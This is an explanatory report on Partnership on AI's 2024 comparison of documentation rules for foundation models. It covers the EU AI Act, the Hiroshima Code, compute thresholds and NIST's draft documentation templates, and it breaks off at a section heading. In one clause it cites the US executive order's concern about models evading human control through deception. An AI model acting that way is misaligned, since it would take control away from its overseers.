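# Partnership on AI's "Policy Alignment on AI Transparency": a comparison of documentation rules for foundation models

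## What did Partnership on AI compare, and why did it look at documentation?

Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit whose partners include technology companies, universities, media organisations and civil-society groups. It writes voluntary guidance on artificial intelligence, and in 2023 it also began working on public policy. In October 2024 it published *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, by John Howell and Stephanie Ifayemi, who was then PAI's head of policy. The 41-page report compares eight "policy frameworks", a term that covers anything from a statute to a statement of principles. It examines the documentation that developers of large AI models are expected to produce for outsiders under each framework, and whether those expectations are compatible. In PAI's *2024 Annual Report*, chief executive Rebecca Finlay called it the organisation's first policy report.

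Five technology companies launched PAI in September 2016, as Parloff reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (2016). Corporate donors provided 80% of its revenue in 2024 and philanthropy provided 14%. In 2025, corporate donors provided 53% and philanthropy 47%, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The rules in Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* limit what donors can control. Companies and nonprofits hold equal numbers of board seats, the main corporate gifts go to general operations without earmarks, and directors do not decide the findings of individual projects. Even so, several of the companies that fund PAI also develop foundation models, and they share an interest in aligned rules because they would save money if one set of documents satisfied several governments.

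### Model cards, datasheets and the case for documentation

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are familiar examples. The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model", which Howell and Ifayemi treat as substantially the same thing. They use "documentation" to mean information that a developer records for regulators, the public, and downstream developers, who build products on someone else's model. A documentation artifact is a specific document of this kind, and the two best known are model cards and datasheets.

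Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. The card has nine sections:

- **Model details:** who developed the model, its date, version, type and licence.
- **Intended use:** the uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope. One sample warning rules out texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).
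- **Factors:** the groups and conditions across which performance may vary, such as age, skin type or environment.
- **Metrics:** the measures of performance and the decision thresholds.
- **Evaluation data:** the datasets behind the test results, and why the developer chose them.
- **Training data:** the same for the data that went into the model, where the developer can provide it.
- **Quantitative analyses:** results for each group and for combinations of groups.
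- **Ethical considerations.**
- **Caveats and recommendations.**

Mitchell and colleagues had small models in mind. Their two worked examples are detectors of smiling faces and toxic comments. But they still expected that some developers would be unable to fully describe their training data.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) is based on a practice in electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In a datasheet, the creators of a dataset answer questions under seven headings: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. They state who paid for the dataset, how many items it holds and whether these are representative of some larger set. They also explain how they obtained the data, what they paid the people who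 collected it, and whether the people it describes consented. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because they hoped the work would make creators think about what they were doing. They also warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. The question about consent is harder to answer for a crawl of the public web, which is the sort of material used to train foundation models, than for a survey.

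Howell and Ifayemi focus on documentation because, they argue, foundation models are hard to regulate by the usual means. Product-safety law deals with risks in a particular sector or use, but a foundation model can be used for almost anything. Nobody can fully explain how the most capable models produce their results, and these models sometimes have abilities that their developers did not expect. Training datasets are so large that it is hard to write a useful description of one. The technology also changes faster than detailed rules can. Finally, firms often build AI products for the public on models that other firms trained. They must then make sure the products are safe and lawful without having seen the training data or run the original tests.

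Documentation doesn't solve these problems by itself, but outsiders can do little about them without it. An auditor needs to know which tests the developer ran, and a court dividing liability needs to know what each firm told the next. Outsiders need records partly because the models are opaque and the datasets are large, but this also makes it hard for developers to write good ones. Publication can also expose security weaknesses, personal data or trade secrets, and regulators, researchers and app developers want different things from the same document. Howell and Ifayemi raise these difficulties but don't resolve them.

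Each firm in the chain behind an AI product can use the records of the firms before it. Partnership on AI (2024) includes a diagram of this chain, which lists Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, among the data providers and Meta's Llama 3 among the models. Suppose a data provider like Common Crawl finds very little Swahili in its collection and records this in the composition section of its datasheet. A model developer who trains on the collection reads the datasheet, tests the model in Swahili, finds that it performs poorly, and puts the result and a warning in the model card. A company that wants to build a health-advice app for East Africa reads the warning and can choose another model, or add Swahili data and test again. If users later complain, a regulator can trace the problem back through the records to see whether the model developer left out the warning or the app company ignored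 it.

If the data provider had written nothing, the model developer might never have thought to run the test, and the app company would have had no warning to read. In practice, the chain is also less tidy. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* notes that one firm may fill several of these roles, that some steps repeat or never happen, and that poor documentation adds to a complexity that can leave some responsibilities with no firm.

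### Three senses of interoperability

The report's word for rules that fit together is "interoperability", and Howell and Ifayemi distinguish three senses of it:

- **Policy interoperability** is the degree to which the requirements of different frameworks are compatible or consistent.
- **Institutional interoperability** concerns the bodies that apply the rules. Two AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) would have it if each accepted the other's test results.
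- **Technical interoperability** concerns whether products and systems work with one another.

The report is about policy interoperability, with some attention to how institutions could support it.

For companies, policy interoperability means being able to comply easily with several frameworks at once. PAI cares more about whether governments converge on good practice, so that auditors and researchers can compare models across borders. If eight governments all asked for the same vague paragraph, companies could comply easily, but comparing their answers would be worthless. Howell and Ifayemi warn repeatedly against such agreement on a "lowest common denominator".

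Howell and Ifayemi also treat interoperability as a matter of degree. At one end of their spectrum, two frameworks have identical content and one document satisfies both. At the other end, the frameworks contradict each other, so a developer who obeys one must break the other. They think the most likely situation is in between, where a developer can meet both sets of requirements but has to prepare separate documents or go through separate evaluations. For example, if one government wants a public summary of training data and another wants a confidential file on the same data, a developer can supply both with extra work. If the second government also prohibited the public summary, no developer could comply with both. Howell and Ifayemi do not ask for identical laws everywhere, since countries have legitimate reasons to differ.

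Howell and Ifayemi give both safety and economic reasons for wanting consistent rules. On the safety side, when rules match, companies gain less from seeking out the most lenient jurisdiction, and governments have less reason to undercut one another. Regulators can check a model against local law more easily, and researchers can compare models from different countries. A government with few AI specialists can adopt a baseline that others have worked out. Howell and Ifayemi also expect greater public trust and lower energy and water use, the latter because countries that let people use models hosted abroad need not duplicate the computing infrastructure.

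Part of the economic case for aligning documentation rules is that model developers would spend less on compliance and could release a model in many countries sooner. Small firms stand to gain the most because they are least able to afford complying with several sets of rules. App developers in countries without a leading model could also compare foreign models properly, choose one, and adapt it to local needs.

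Howell and Ifayemi argue for these benefits but do not measure them or estimate the cost of inconsistent documentation. They report that the people they consulted in industry, civil society and academia widely agreed that the subject is important. That is some evidence that the case persuades people who know the field, though many of those people came from PAI's own network. The environmental argument looks the weakest, because it depends much more on permission to use models across borders than on what goes into a model card.

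### The eight frameworks and the method

Howell and Ifayemi wanted a sample of policy frameworks from leading AI-developing jurisdictions. They looked for a mix of national, regional and multilateral frameworks, both binding rules and statements of principle, and some texts meant to encourage a shared approach. They kept the number small so they could compare the wording closely. The table shows the eight frameworks as they stood in October 2024.

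| Framework | Issuer | Binding or voluntary | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Voluntary | AI systems in general |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | AI Seoul Summit, with 16 developers | Voluntary | General-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models |
| Hiroshima Code of Conduct | G7 | Voluntary | The most advanced AI systems, including foundation models |
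| Council of Europe AI Convention | Council of Europe | Binding on states that join, once in force | AI systems, as they affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| EU AI Act | European Union | Binding | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those "with systemic risk"; also high-risk AI systems |
| Executive Order 14110 | US President | Partly binding | "Dual-use" foundation models that could pose serious security risks; also federal agencies' own AI work |
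| AI Risk Management Framework, with its Generative AI Profile | US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Voluntary | AI systems; the profile deals with generative foundation models |
| AI White Paper and follow-up | UK government | Voluntary guidance for regulators | AI systems, sector by sector |

The comparison covers documents as different as a treaty, a management manual and a list of company promises because of how Howell and Ifayemi think policy should develop. In their view, research informs broad international principles, multilateral codes make the principles more specific, national laws turn them into rules, and technical standards supply the detail. They therefore expect some texts to be much vaguer than others. That is reasonable, but the vagueness makes them less likely to find a conflict, because a vague text can hardly contradict a precise one.

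PAI's Policy Steering Committee, a panel of outside experts, guided the work plan. Howell and Ifayemi did desk research, consulted people from companies, civil society, universities and nonprofits, and tested their first ideas at a virtual workshop in August 2024. They then sorted the documentation provisions by stage in a model's life (research and development, release, the period after release, or throughout) and marked those that call for a specific artifact. They also noted which models each framework covers, who oversees it and what further rules its issuer planned.

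*Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* uses a ninth text, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, for comparison. The guidance sorts models into three levels of capability and four types of release, and its recommendations vary accordingly. One recommendation is that developers publish a "key ingredient list", which can include the computing power behind a model, its number of parameters, its architecture and the approach to its training data. The guidance is a useful example of what fuller documentation might contain. But Partnership on AI (PAI) wrote it, so a government text that falls short of it differs from PAI's view of good practice rather than from an agreed standard.

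### Limits of the design

Howell and Ifayemi used dots in their tables to show which kinds of provision each framework contains, and short summaries to give the substance. They did not score how demanding each provision is, or place any two frameworks at a point on their own spectrum. A reader who doubts their judgement of how well the frameworks fit together has to check the original wording, which is manageable with eight texts but would be much harder with thirty.

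The report names 41 contributors. Ten of them worked for large technology companies: four at Microsoft, three at Google DeepMind, two at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and one at Apple. One of the Microsoft contributors, Natasha Crampton, joined PAI's board the same year. Nobody on the list came from OpenAI or Meta, which were both PAI partners in 2024, or from Anthropic, which was not. The acknowledgements give the names as examples, so others may have taken part. People from all three companies had helped with the deployment guidance, according to Partnership on AI (2023), and some of their views may have reached the report through that guidance.

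The absence of the missing companies has little effect on the tables, which are based on published texts that anyone can check. It matters more where the report relies on opinion, such as its view that dataset documentation most needs a common standard, because staff who would have to write that documentation could have explained what is practical.

The choice of frameworks is the more serious limitation. The comparison includes no framework from China, a leading developer of AI, and no national framework from the Global South. Only a few of the named contributors are from organisations there, among them Richard Mathenge of the African Content Moderators Union and two people from the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles in Argentina.

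Howell and Ifayemi acknowledge that a fairly small number of countries, mainly in the Global North, developed most of the frameworks, and that the texts are likely to embody those countries' values and priorities. They call the sample a starting point and say that work towards global interoperability must equally reflect the Global South. They also argue that the EU and G7 deserve early attention because their members host most of the leading developers and because other governments are likely to follow the first detailed rules. These are fair reasons to begin there, but they do not explain why the comparison leaves out China. The choice of frameworks also limits what the comparison can establish, because most of them come from governments that already negotiate with one another in the G7 and the OECD.

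## Where did the eight frameworks agree, and what did they leave unsettled?

Howell and Ifayemi found that the eight frameworks largely agree that a developer should record the model's architecture and algorithms, its training data, its capabilities, the tests the developer ran and their results, and the uses that suit the model. The four kinds of document that come up most often are technical documentation, which describes how a developer built, trained and tested a model; instructions for use; information about datasets; and incident reports. Most of the frameworks give little detail about what these documents should contain, and none prescribes a form for them.

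The agreement is also uneven, because half of the frameworks contain little more than principles or promises. Under the OECD AI Principles, people should get "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the data and logic behind an AI system's output. States that join the Council of Europe convention must require enough documentation for people to seek a remedy when an AI system violates their rights. The UK white paper calls for documentation of key decisions. The Seoul commitments go further, because the companies promised to publish their risk assessments, their risk thresholds and what they would do if a model reached one. All four texts still leave developers to decide which documents to write.

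The remaining frameworks are more specific. NIST's framework and its Generative AI Profile recommend documenting risks, test sets, metrics, data curation and environmental effects, among other things, but don't specify which tests to run, which documents to produce or who should receive them. The US order requires developers to report to the federal government but imposes no broader documentation duties on them. Only the order and the EU AI Act require a developer to notify a government while a model is still in development.

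### The EU AI Act and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct

Howell and Ifayemi paid particular attention to the EU AI Act and the Hiroshima Code because both call for specific documents and were due to become more detailed. The table sets their comparison beside the wording of the Act and the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*.

| Subject | EU AI Act | Hiroshima Code of Conduct |
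|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | A list of required contents; goes to the EU's AI Office on request | Regularly updated; a few examples of contents |
| Material for downstream developers | A separate list of required contents | "Instructions for use", with the same examples of contents |
| Training data | Public summary, on an AI Office template | Records that make datasets traceable; no duty to publish them |
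| Public report on the model | None, apart from the training-data summary | "Transparency reports" for all significant new releases |
| Incidents | For models with systemic risk, reports of serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities | Records of reported incidents; developers should "work towards" sharing reports |

Howell and Ifayemi use training data as their main example of a difference over what developers should make public. A developer that follows only the Code can keep its dataset records private, while the EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary. The Code calls on developers to publish details of their evaluations, but under Article 53 of the Act the results go into technical documentation that the AI Office can request. Neither text is stricter overall, and a developer could satisfy both by publishing the data summary and the test results.

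The Code leaves the contents of transparency reports unclear. They should contain "meaningful information", and the G7 gives four examples: details of evaluations, the model's capacities and limitations, an assessment of its effects and risks, and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). But the same examples apply to instructions for use and technical documentation. One developer could put its red-teaming results in a public report and another in an internal file, and both could claim to have followed the Code.

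The Code's fourth action asks developers to work towards reporting incidents to one another, governments, civil society and academia. Howell and Ifayemi include this in one of their tables, but they also write that the Code recommends recording incidents and does not address reporting by model providers, which slightly overstates the difference on incidents. The Code does not, however, define a reportable incident, set a deadline or name an authority to receive the report.

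### How much detail the AI Act contains

The verdict that the frameworks are "light on details" fits the Code well but the EU AI Act less well. The Act's *Annex XI* lists eleven items that the technical documentation for every general-purpose model must cover. They include the architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and number of data points, how the developer obtained and filtered the data, the computation and time used for training, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers of models with systemic risk must add three more: their evaluation methods and results, their adversarial testing, and the architecture of the whole system.

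This is a substantial list, and Howell and Ifayemi acknowledge that the Act is more specific than the other frameworks. But two developers could comply with the Act and still produce documents that can't be compared. The annex does not define a "data point", so one developer might count web pages and another might count tokens. Developers can use public tests or other methods, so their scores may come from different tests. The list also applies only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", which gives developers some room to decide how much to write.

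Downstream developers get less information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page also lists eleven items, many of which repeat Annex XI, but it omits the number of data points, the training computation and the energy consumption. Howell and Ifayemi's table includes a duty to tell downstream developers about a model's capabilities and limitations, but no item in Annex XII specifies what to disclose about limitations. A company building a health-advice app for East Africa would learn the type and origin of the training data, but the list would not clearly entitle it to the model's test results in Swahili.

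Howell and Ifayemi are right that no framework settled the form of these documents. They are also right about the content, except that the Act had already settled much of what technical documentation must contain.

### Where conflicts could begin

One of the four "risks and opportunities" Howell and Ifayemi describe is that the EU and the G7 might fill in the details of similar documents differently. Howell and Ifayemi considered coordination urgent because work on the EU's codes of practice was about to start in late 2024.

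The frameworks also differ in legal force. Only the EU AI Act and parts of the US executive order placed binding duties on developers, and Howell and Ifayemi expected many international texts to remain voluntary. They still want binding and voluntary frameworks to match, because consistent documents help auditors and researchers whether or not a law requires them, and because voluntary texts can shape later laws.

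Without more guidance, developers do not know what to write and outsiders get documents of little use. But each additional body that writes guidance creates another chance for the rules to diverge.

The last risk is a conflict with laws that are not about AI. Some of the people Howell and Ifayemi consulted worried that a duty to document certain categories of personal data could conflict with data minimisation, the privacy rule that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. For example, a developer might need to record people's ethnicity to show that a dataset represents different groups fairly. Copyrighted training material was another concern. The people consulted disagreed about how serious these problems were, and Howell and Ifayemi treated these other laws as outside the scope of their work.

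That omission is significant because privacy law prohibits some disclosures, while none of the documentation provisions in the paper's tables do. Privacy law is therefore more likely to directly contradict a framework than any two of the eight frameworks are to contradict each other. Copyright is also directly relevant to the Act's public summary of training data. A later European Commission notice lists transparency about protected text and data among the summary's aims.

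### Two compute thresholds and two ideas of risk

The frameworks also differ over which models they cover. Only the EU AI Act and the US order use compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which extra rules apply. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and the European Commission can also designate other models. The US order set its initial reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, but at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

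These numbers are based on different ideas of risk. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The US order addresses "dual-use foundation models", which perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety. Its examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

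The two definitions overlap, but some models would fall under only one. A very capable chatbot that discriminated against millions of people could pose a systemic risk in the EU through its effect on fundamental rights, without posing the dangers the US order describes. A model trained on DNA sequences with 5×10^23 operations would exceed the US biological threshold but be 20 times below the EU one, and it might also be too specialised to count as a general-purpose model. The US order was therefore more lenient for most models but stricter for biological ones.

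Howell and Ifayemi warn that the thresholds could move further apart, because each government could revise its number to fit its own definition of risk. Setting the two numbers equal would not prevent this. They also note that experts dispute whether computation is a good measure of risk.

The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments set no numerical threshold for which models they cover. They apply to the "most advanced" systems, or to those that match or exceed them, but don't make clear whether that means the best models of 2023 and 2024 or the best at any given time. Which models are covered affects documentation because developers mostly document the tests they have to run. If a model has to undergo special testing in only one jurisdiction, regulators elsewhere may have no comparable results.

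### One model under eight frameworks

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, of which two run the model forward and four work out how to adjust it:

6 × (4×10^11 parameters) × (1.5×10^13 tokens) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP

The result is 3.6 times the EU threshold and just over a third of the general US threshold. The table shows the developer's obligations in October 2024.

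| Framework | Did it cover the model? | What the developer owed |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, as a model with systemic risk | Nothing yet; the duties applied from 2 August 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | No, the model was below 10^26 | No report on the model |
| Hiroshima Code of Conduct | Probably, as one of the most advanced systems | Voluntary transparency report, instructions for use, technical documentation and incident records |
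| Seoul commitments | If the developer had signed and the model was advanced enough | Public information on capabilities, limitations and risk assessments, as promised |
| NIST framework and profile | Yes | Voluntary records of risks, tests and data curation |
| OECD AI Principles | Yes, as AI in general | Voluntary "meaningful information" |
| Council of Europe convention | Not in force, and addressed to states | Nothing |
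| UK white paper | Only through guidance to sector regulators | No specific document |

In October 2024, none of the eight frameworks legally required the developer to write any documents about this model. The US order separately required owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second to report them. A cluster of that size could in theory finish this training run in 100 hours. One a tenth as powerful would take about six weeks at full speed but would fall below the reporting threshold, so the developer could have used it to train the model without telling the US government anything under the order.

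If the developer used three times as many tokens, training would take 1.08×10^26 FLOP and the model would be above both thresholds. The US government would ask how the company protected the training run, who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and how the model performed in red-teaming in areas such as biological weapons and software vulnerabilities. The EU's technical documentation instead covers architecture, data sources and energy use. The two overlap mainly in the results of adversarial testing. The developer could comply with both but would have to prepare two quite different files.

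Even the US procedure was unfinished. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers notify it every quarter about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Developers would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and the public could comment until 11 October. A new president rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

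### Was the absence of conflict a form of agreement?

Howell and Ifayemi's main finding is that the frameworks had no significant interoperability problems yet. This is correct with respect to compliance, since a developer could have followed all eight at once. The example also shows how little the binding frameworks required at the time.

The lack of conflict between the frameworks is weak evidence that they agree, because vague texts rarely conflict. For example, the OECD and the G7 both ask for "meaningful information", but neither defines it. Howell and Ifayemi partly concede this when they call the lack of conflict unsurprising, given how little detail many of the frameworks contain.

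"Policy Alignment on AI Transparency" does not apply the finding to its preferred measure of interoperability, which is whether auditors and researchers can compare models across borders. The frameworks were already failing by that measure in 2024, because they did not require developers to run the same tests, count data in the same way or put the same facts in the same document. The shared list of subjects doesn't produce comparable documents, but it is still useful because governments that agree on what to document have less left to negotiate.

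Two other studies from the period appear to contradict each other. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, compared the Hiroshima Code with the rules and guidance of Canada, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, and found "a high degree of interoperability". Giardini, Fischer and Fritz (2024), who work on the digital regulation database Digital Policy Alert, compared 11 sets of rules from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the US. In *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On*, they found that national transparency rules diverge.

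Much of the difference comes from the level of detail at which the studies compared the rules. Habuka and Socol de la Osa took the Code's principles and listed the sections of each country's texts that cover them. This shows whether a country addresses a subject, such as public reporting, but not how closely its rules match another country's. Giardini and colleagues broke the OECD's principles down into 74 separate requirements and compared the wording. All 11 sets of rules required some technical disclosure, which fits the convergence that Howell and Ifayemi found, but the specific requirements differed. Brazil's bill covered all AI systems but required limited detail in no particular format, while the EU covered only high-risk systems and general-purpose models but listed exactly what their developers must disclose.

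The choice of countries also affects how much agreement a study finds. The G7 wrote its Code to fit its members' existing policies, and Japan copied the underlying principles into its own business guidelines, so they were likely to match well. Giardini and colleagues included China, which is missing from Howell and Ifayemi's sample, and three countries outside the G7 whose rules were still bills. But the choice of countries can't explain all the differences between the studies' findings, because all three cover the EU AI Act, the US order and NIST's framework.

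Giardini and colleagues also looked at a wider range of rules, including labels on AI-generated content and notices that people are dealing with a machine. Differences among those rules do not prove that documentation rules for foundation models diverge. Their more relevant finding, on technical disclosure, supports Howell and Ifayemi's worry about what happens when governments add detail. Even Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who are the most optimistic, conclude that the Code's lack of specificity limits its practical use, and they want the G7 to adopt a standard format for transparency reports.

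## What did the report recommend, and has anyone written the standard it asked for?

Howell and Ifayemi made nine recommendations, most of them to governments. The table gives the main reason for each.

| No. | Addressed to | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National governments and the EU | Cooperate on the thresholds that decide which models need extra rules | Developers mostly document the tests they have to run, so common coverage makes records easier to compare |
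| 2A | The G7 presidency, which Canada held in 2025 | Add detail to the Hiroshima Code on thresholds, risks and documents, in step with the EU's codes of practice | More detail would strengthen the OECD's monitoring and bring the Code closer to EU rules |
| 2B | The EU's AI Office, AI Board and Commission, and the drafters of the codes | Make compatibility with other leading frameworks a key objective | Later rules elsewhere are likely to follow the first detailed ones |
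| 3A | Standards bodies, with help from industry and governments | Bring in social as well as technical expertise, and help civil society, academics and the Global South take part | Standards can involve judgements about rights, labour and fairness |
| 3B | Standards bodies and industry | Give priority to standard documentation artifacts, such as datasheets | Industry proposes much of the work, so little happens without its support |
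| 4 | International research initiatives | Give priority to research that supports documentation standards | Experts did not agree on best practice |
| 5A | National governments | Continue joint work on safety science, with more specific commitments and tracking of progress | A shared view of the risks helps to settle what documents should contain |
| 5B | National governments | Support AI safety institutes with similar functions and enough resources and powers | Trusted evaluations could later allow countries to accept one another's results |
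| 5C | Nobody named | Support and enlarge the network of institutes | Members can share expertise and information about models |

For recommendation 2A, Howell and Ifayemi suggested that the G7 could develop the Hiroshima Code until it qualified as a code of practice under the AI Act, but the EU published its own code in July 2025. It is hard to tell whether anyone has carried out some of the other recommendations, because none of the nine includes a measure of success and 2B applies only "to the extent practicable".

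### The lowest common denominator

Howell and Ifayemi warn against aligning rules to the lowest common denominator because this would spread weak practice from one country to the next. They argue that governments should pursue interoperability once "a good baseline of practice has first been achieved".

But Howell and Ifayemi also advise governments to start early, because incompatible rules become hard to change. They report that, as of October 2024, experts agreed on neither the minimum nor the best practice for documenting foundation models. A government could not follow both pieces of advice literally. Waiting for good practice to emerge could let the rules diverge, while aligning at once might commit the government to something untested.

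Many documentation frameworks had been proposed. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), Winecoff and Bogen, who both contributed to PAI's report, analysed 37 of them and 21 empirical studies of their use. They thought the question of how documentation improves AI governance was underexplored.

Howell and Ifayemi propose joint research, with voluntary guidance such as PAI's to fill the gap. Governments could also reduce the tension by agreeing early on a document's headings and units of measurement, then asking for more demanding content as the evidence improves. However, a format with few mandatory entries could itself become the lowest common denominator.

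### The case for standards, and the obstacles

The people PAI consulted strongly supported using technical standards to align documentation. A standard is voluntary unless a law gives it legal force, but a court can use it to judge whether a firm behaved reasonably, and an auditor can certify a product against it. If several countries accept the same standard, the same audit can help a developer in all of them. The leading international bodies include SC 42, an AI committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. In 2024, existing AI standards contained little specific to foundation models.

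Howell and Ifayemi acknowledge several obstacles. Standards depend on scientific agreement, which was missing for some of the risks of foundation models. Standards bodies generally charge membership fees and keep drafts and finished texts behind paywalls. Taking part also requires time and technical skill that many civil-society groups lack. Their absence matters because some choices that seem technical are political. Howell and Ifayemi think, for example, that democratic institutions should probably decide how much bias in a model is acceptable.

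The procedure is also slow, so a new standard cannot meet an immediate need for guidance. Howell and Ifayemi consider the delay less serious for standards on management and process, which need fewer revisions.

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write "harmonised standards" for the EU's AI Act, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the Act. These standards must therefore use the Act's definition of risk and its treatment of fundamental rights, so they are likely to differ from international standards in some respects. Howell and Ifayemi expected harmonised standards for general-purpose models to be some way off, with the EU's code of practice serving in the meantime.

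### NIST's "zero draft"

The closest thing to the standard PAI wanted comes from NIST, the US standards agency. In March 2025 it launched a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are detailed first versions of standards for other bodies to develop. NIST says stakeholders had repeatedly asked for AI standards that arrive faster and draw on wider expertise. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* explains that the agency offered four topics and took up two, testing and the public documentation of datasets and models. NIST attributes its choice of topics to community input, so it is unclear whether PAI's recommendation played any part.

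NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) appeared in September 2025. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) was the first full draft, published in July 2026, 21 months after PAI's report. NIST took comments until 16 September and described the next revision as "possibly final".

NIST then plans to submit the text to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes it as a new project and SC 42 accepts, the international committee will negotiate the text by its usual procedure, and NIST will be "just one voice among many". So far, NIST has written a draft of the standard, but no standards body has adopted one.

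The pilot removes some of the obstacles at the drafting stage, since anyone can read the text for free and comment by email. Civil-society groups use such openings. For example, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) joined 17 others in commenting on a different NIST draft, about benchmark tests for language models. But membership fees and paywalls are likely to return once the documentation draft enters the formal process.

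### Templates, profiles and conformity

The draft contains one template for datasets and one for models. Each has a few broad fields, and only the field that identifies the dataset or model is mandatory. A "profile" adapts a template to a setting, such as medical data or a country with its own rules. Anyone can write a profile, which may add fields or make optional ones mandatory but may not loosen the template's requirements. Amironesei and Dunietz supply a default profile for each template. The table compares the status of the main fields.

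| Field | Dataset template | Default dataset profile | Model template | Default model profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required in some cases | Optional | Required in some cases |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Required | Not included | Not included |
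| Design | Not included | Not included | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Not included | Not included | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Required in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended in some cases | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

Use of the standard would be voluntary. A developer who claims conformity must say whether the document follows the basic template or a particular profile, and must fill in every mandatory field. Information that matches a field must go in that field, and nothing unrelated may go there. These rules control where developers put information much more than whether they disclose it.

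Even under the default profile, a model document could conform with little more than the model's identity, a short description, a document version number and any applicable licence terms. It would not have to mention training data or test results. The stricter dataset profile requires some account of what a dataset contains and how its creators built it, and a description of any personal information they know it includes. But model developers don't have to attach a dataset document, and those who do can relax the profile's requirements for information they lack or cannot reveal.

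In the earlier example, a web archive contains very little Swahili. The default profile recommends that the data provider list this gap as a limitation if it knows about it, and that the model developer report any poor Swahili results its tests reveal. Because these are only recommendations, both firms could omit this information and still claim conformity. The company building a health-advice app would then have two conforming documents without knowing that the model performs badly in the language its users speak.

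The draft also still allows some differences in measurement that make documents hard to compare. Dataset size is optional, and developers may give it in tokens, bytes or images. NIST suggested in its 2025 outline that a second standard could later explain how to fill in each field, as ISO and IEC have done with their paired standards on information security.

Profiles are the most promising feature for interoperability because developers could use the same structure in several countries and add detail where the law requires it. An EU profile, for instance, could make the training and evaluation fields mandatory. It could also add the computation and energy used in training, which the AI Act requires developers to document but the default design and training fields omit. The templates would still not fully suit regulators, because they are meant for public documents, and Amironesei and Dunietz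 expect documents for regulators to be more thorough.

### Objections from civil society and business

The draft covers models but not whole AI systems. It defines a model as an architecture and its parameters, which excludes components such as a separate filter that blocks harmful answers. NIST acknowledged substantial interest in documenting systems but judged that researchers and companies had too little experience doing so to support a standard.

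The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the US nonprofit where Winecoff and Bogen worked, objected to this exclusion in its comments on the 2025 outline. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact. It pointed to several existing research frameworks for system documentation and asked NIST to commit to future work on the subject. The objection is serious because the public uses systems rather than bare models. A document about the model alone could overstate a chatbot's dangers by leaving out its filters, or understate them by leaving out the tools it can operate.

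CDT also wanted advice on what small organisations should document first, separate treatment of data for different stages of training and for evaluation, and a clearer definition of "robustness". The July draft still leaves systems to future work, but it asks developers to distinguish the stages at which they used each dataset. Its entry on robustness covers resistance to deliberate attack and consistent performance when conditions change, the two meanings CDT had identified.

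Business groups worried about disclosing too much. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, praised the flexible model template but asked for less prescriptive language. The Chamber wanted NIST to remove the entries on types of algorithm, number of parameters and hyperparameters (the settings that control training). It also warned that detailed dataset records could breach licensing contracts and expose companies to lawsuits. BSA (2025), a software industry association, asked for different tiers of documentation and better protection of proprietary information.

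Amironesei and Dunietz kept all three entries that the Chamber wanted to remove, but made none of them mandatory. Companies can therefore withhold these facts from the public and still conform to the draft. That may be a reasonable concession to get a voluntary standard widely adopted, but it makes the standard less useful for comparing models. The AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to record a model's architecture and number of parameters for regulators.

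### Existing model cards against the templates

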